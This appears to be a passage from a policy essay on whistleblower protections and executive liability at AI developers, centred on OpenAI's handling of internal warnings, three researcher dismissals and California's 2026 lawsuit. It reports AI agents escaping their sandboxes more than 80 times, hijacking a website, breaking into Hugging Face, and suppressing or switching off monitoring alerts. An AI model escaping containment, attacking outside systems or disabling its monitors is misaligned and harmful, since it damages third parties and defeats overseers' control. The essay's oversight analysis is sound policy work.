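| New York, general law | Protected if substantial and specific | Many protected | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Not protected unless it also breaches the act | Protected | No |
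| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Protected if substantial and specific | Protected, perhaps with gaps | No |

The bill still has gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that it could leave out evaluators hired to test models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws such as SB 53. The bill would make gagging agreements unenforceable against a whistleblower, but employees who don't know this may stay silent anyway. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch would therefore make it illegal for a company to impose such an agreement, as the SEC's rule does. They also want the bill to state that taking back an employee's shares is retaliation. Courts might reach that conclusion anyway, but an employee would have to risk losing her shares to find out.

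In one respect, SB 53 would do more than the federal bill to get warnings to the top of a company. The federal bill would protect a researcher who warned her manager of a danger, but it would not require the manager to tell anyone else. If Congress paired the bill with criminal penalties for executives who knew of a danger, executives would still have a reason to prefer that the manager not pass the warning on. A rule requiring companies to give their directors the staff's original words would make it harder for managers to withhold warnings.

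Supporters have tried to pass these protections in several ways. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in November and, like other bills before Congress, will lapse in January unless it passes first.

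## How internal warnings have fared at AI developers

Most public information about internal warnings at AI developers concerns OpenAI. Its staff have complained publicly more often than staff at other developers, and outsiders have examined its failures more closely. This makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI treats warnings any better.

### The exit agreements of 2024

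Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise.

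Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that documents with his signature later surfaced. The signature does not prove that he had read the clause about shares. The article also reports that Todor Markov, a former researcher, accused Altman of lying to staff about what he knew, in an affidavit supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

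Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, says he wrote a memo calling for OpenAI to protect its models' secrets better against foreign spies, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #8*. He says he sent it to the board after a major security incident, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says the stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, which he considered normal practice. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

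In June 2024, the signatories of the "right to warn" letter asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed. VentureBeat printed the letter in full in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. That summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI to describe its non-retaliation policies and to say who receives reports made through its reporting channels.

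### What the companies promise their staff

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, in which it offers an anonymous hotline and promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect that month, Anthropic let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promised that no agreement would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, bans retaliation against anyone who reports a possible breach of the code, but a researcher whose model has left its sandbox might struggle to say which part of the code anyone had breached.

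The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven developers in July 2025. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that OpenAI did so after the scandal over its exit agreements. No company scored better than C+ overall, though the grades covered much more than whistleblowing. SB 53 has since required large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, but not to publish their whistleblowing policies.

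A reporting policy is worth more to staff if the people who ultimately receive reports can act on them. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman among its first members, according to OpenAI (2024), so he would have helped to judge any complaint about his own decisions. He left the committee that September. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked on AI standards for the US government and could presumably understand a technical memo. OpenAI has also agreed with two states that its directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the company's move to a more conventional corporate structure. A researcher whose warning reaches these directors therefore has a better chance of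 seeing them act than Ed Pierson had with Boeing's board, at least in principle.

### Signs before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff and systems detected several signs of trouble before July 2026. The least certain concerns a German website. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited outside researchers who think the company knew by June that its agents had hijacked the site, and that it took steps to cut off their access. The office asked why OpenAI had not disclosed this.

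| When | Warning sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees e-mail top executives about weak monitoring of models under test | The executives ignore them, according to Frenkel and colleagues |
| Late May | An internal team notices models getting out to the open internet | Unclear how far up the company the news went |
| By June | OpenAI apparently learns that agents have hijacked a German website | It apparently cuts off their access, but tells nobody outside |
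| 27 June | An alert | The evaluation continues |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI learns of it only days later |

A House letter published by Representative Casar's office also concluded, from both companies' disclosures, that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until several days after it happened. According to California, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether the team that saw the escapes in May reported them to the executives who had received the e-mail about monitoring. The failure could therefore resemble General Motors', where different people had different pieces of the information, or Boeing's, where executives had a clear warning and carried on.

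Two employees sent written criticism to the company's leaders, so fear did not silence everyone. There is no public evidence that anyone else kept quiet for fear of prosecution. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to attribute its failure to missed signals, and most of the employees who watched the tests have not told their side.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had recently publicly expressed alarm about the direction of AI. According to thezvi, Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

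Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. METR is a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak was the two groups' technical contact. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes a post in which he wrote that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing.

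Balesni says he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He had been working on a commitment between companies to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to the Associated Press (2026).

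By contrast, OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that, by the researchers' account, she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message and told the executive.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

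The two sides seem to agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to outside organisations and that Wang opened a message not meant for her. They disagree about whether the two men acted within the limits of their jobs, and whether these were OpenAI's real reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI has not published its investigation or said what information the researchers mishandled. Privacy and the prospect of a lawsuit would give any employer some reason to withhold those details. It would also help to know whether colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs. METR, which saw part of what Korbak sent, declined to comment on the dismissals.

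Koch (2026) and two other critics of the industry emphasize the timing of the dismissals in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. On 12 September Altman praised the idea of giving outside evaluators the access that employees have. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits developers to working with an external auditor or evaluator. The dismissals followed two days later. The sequence is awkward for OpenAI, but it fits either explanation. A company about to open its records to more outsiders might also become stricter about who may send what to whom.

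No lawsuit by any of the three seems to have become public. SB 53 might not help Korbak much if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR, because it does not protect reports to an outside evaluator. But if he could show that his warnings to colleagues contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly warned of losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

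### Whether colleagues went quiet

The three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees and then published the letter on 8 October. They feared that how the company had talked about their dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers keep talking to safety researchers elsewhere. They also asked it to explain clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

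An OpenAI research leader replied in a staff memo that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. That promise may reassure few staff until they see the rules. An employee who does not know which messages to METR would get her fired will probably send fewer, even if OpenAI acted fairly in October.

Direct evidence of a chilling effect is limited. It consists mostly of the letter, Wang's posts and the opinions of people who had already left, such as Pamela Mishkin, who told staff at every lab that they could lose their jobs at any moment. According to the blog thezvi, current staff made no comment in the first days. Silence about colleagues' dismissals is common at any company, though, and it doesn't show that anyone withheld a safety report.

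A better test would compare reports made through OpenAI's anonymous channel before and after October, but the company has not published those figures. Public letters offer a cruder test. After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, which Wang guessed was 8 to 10 per cent of their staff, signed a call to slow development. If a similar letter next year attracted far fewer names from OpenAI than from its rivals, that would suggest OpenAI's staff had become warier, unless they had changed their minds.

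### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about doing so. No court has tested these allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

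The case is civil. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. The suit names two OpenAI entities but no executive. It also includes up to 100 unidentified defendants, whom the state could name later. Florida's suit over ChatGPT's effects on users does name Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that he and the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI. That allegation is also untested.

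California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state may count violations in other ways, such as by misleading statement, but the orders would still probably matter more than the money.

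The Unfair Competition Law does not generally require proof that a business knew it was breaking the law, though a court considers wilfulness when setting the penalty. The state still strongly emphasizes what OpenAI knew. It argues at the start of the complaint that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, deliberately removed safeguards from models under test, and did not follow its own policies. It adds that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The complaint also quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control of AI in the very near term.

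California can allege both "ignored" and "missed" because it is suing the company, not a person. A prosecutor trying to jail an executive for a crime that requires knowledge would have to choose between them.

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of those incidents were public when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The article notes that a loss of control is not the same as a successful attack. Other developers might conclude that keeping such a count is risky, but the state also complains about the incidents OpenAI did not disclose, so a developer that kept no count would probably not have satisfied it either.

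The attorney general's office seems to have had few of OpenAI's internal documents when it sued. It complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so. If the case goes ahead, each side will have to hand over relevant documents, and the e-mail about weak monitoring could be among them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the attorney general's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, which gives OpenAI's staff another place to take warnings that their managers have set aside.

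### What the threat of prison might have changed

Of the warnings in this record, the two employees' e-mail most resembles the memo that Donald Blankenship received, because it was in writing and went to executives with the power to act. If those executives could have gone to prison for ignoring a known danger, they might have paid for better monitoring, which costs much less than cancelling a model. However, an executive could have read an e-mail about weak monitoring as one more request for staff and money. The escapes in May were far more specific evidence of danger, but it is unclear whether any executive heard of them. A prosecutor would want proof that one person knew about both the weak monitoring and the escapes.

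A law that held executives liable only for what they knew would therefore have given OpenAI's executives reason both to answer the e-mail and to avoid asking for details of what happened in May. Under the "reason to know" standard in the Hawley-Murphy bill, the general warning alone might have obliged them to ask.

For the three dismissed researchers, the effect is harder to predict. METR's investigators create a record of what OpenAI knew, and OpenAI can't delete it. An executive who feared prosecution might have had lawyers approve every message to METR, or refused to let METR in. She might also have hesitated to dismiss people who knew a great deal about the attack and could testify, since a jury may suspect a company that dismisses its own investigators. A careful lawyer could give her either piece of advice, depending partly on whether the executive expected METR's findings to help her.

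Personal criminal exposure would have made the exit agreements more tempting to executives. Former employees make good witnesses, and an executive who risks prison has more reason to want them quiet than one who risks embarrassment, even though no such agreement could lawfully stop them from talking to prosecutors.

California's civil case might have moved more slowly if the company's executives had feared criminal charges. Unlike the company, they have a right against self-incrimination, so they could have refused to testify. They could also have asked the judge to pause the case until prosecutors had finished. Other developers might then have waited years for details that could help them find the same holes in their own sandboxes.

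### Shares, secrets and outside evaluators

Such a threat would work differently at AI developers. Because researchers hold shares, a memo that delays a launch may cost its author money even if nobody retaliates, whereas General Motors' engineers mostly had only their jobs to lose. But an AI safety researcher can often find work at a rival quickly, which should make her bolder. If she leaves, the original developer loses the person who knew about the fault. A rival may also be reluctant to hire her if she was dismissed for mishandling confidential information.

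Trade secrets complicate warnings at AI developers more than they did at Boeing or Volkswagen. A researcher explaining why a new model is hard to monitor may have to describe how the company built it, which competitors would like to know. The three researchers had to deny being the source for an article in The Information about OpenAI's new designs, which are harder to monitor. A company can sincerely object to such a leak and also use the objection to get rid of a critic, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it is doing so.

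Outside evaluators such as METR could do some of what NASA does for pilots. But METR has no legal right to enter a developer's offices, and it can't promise anyone immunity. It sees only what the developer lets it see, and it relies on the developer's own employees, such as Korbak, to explain the records.

In some cases no person may receive the warning in time. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Fear of prison can't make an executive act on an alert she never received, though it might persuade her to pay for monitors that a model cannot reach and for tests that stop automatically.
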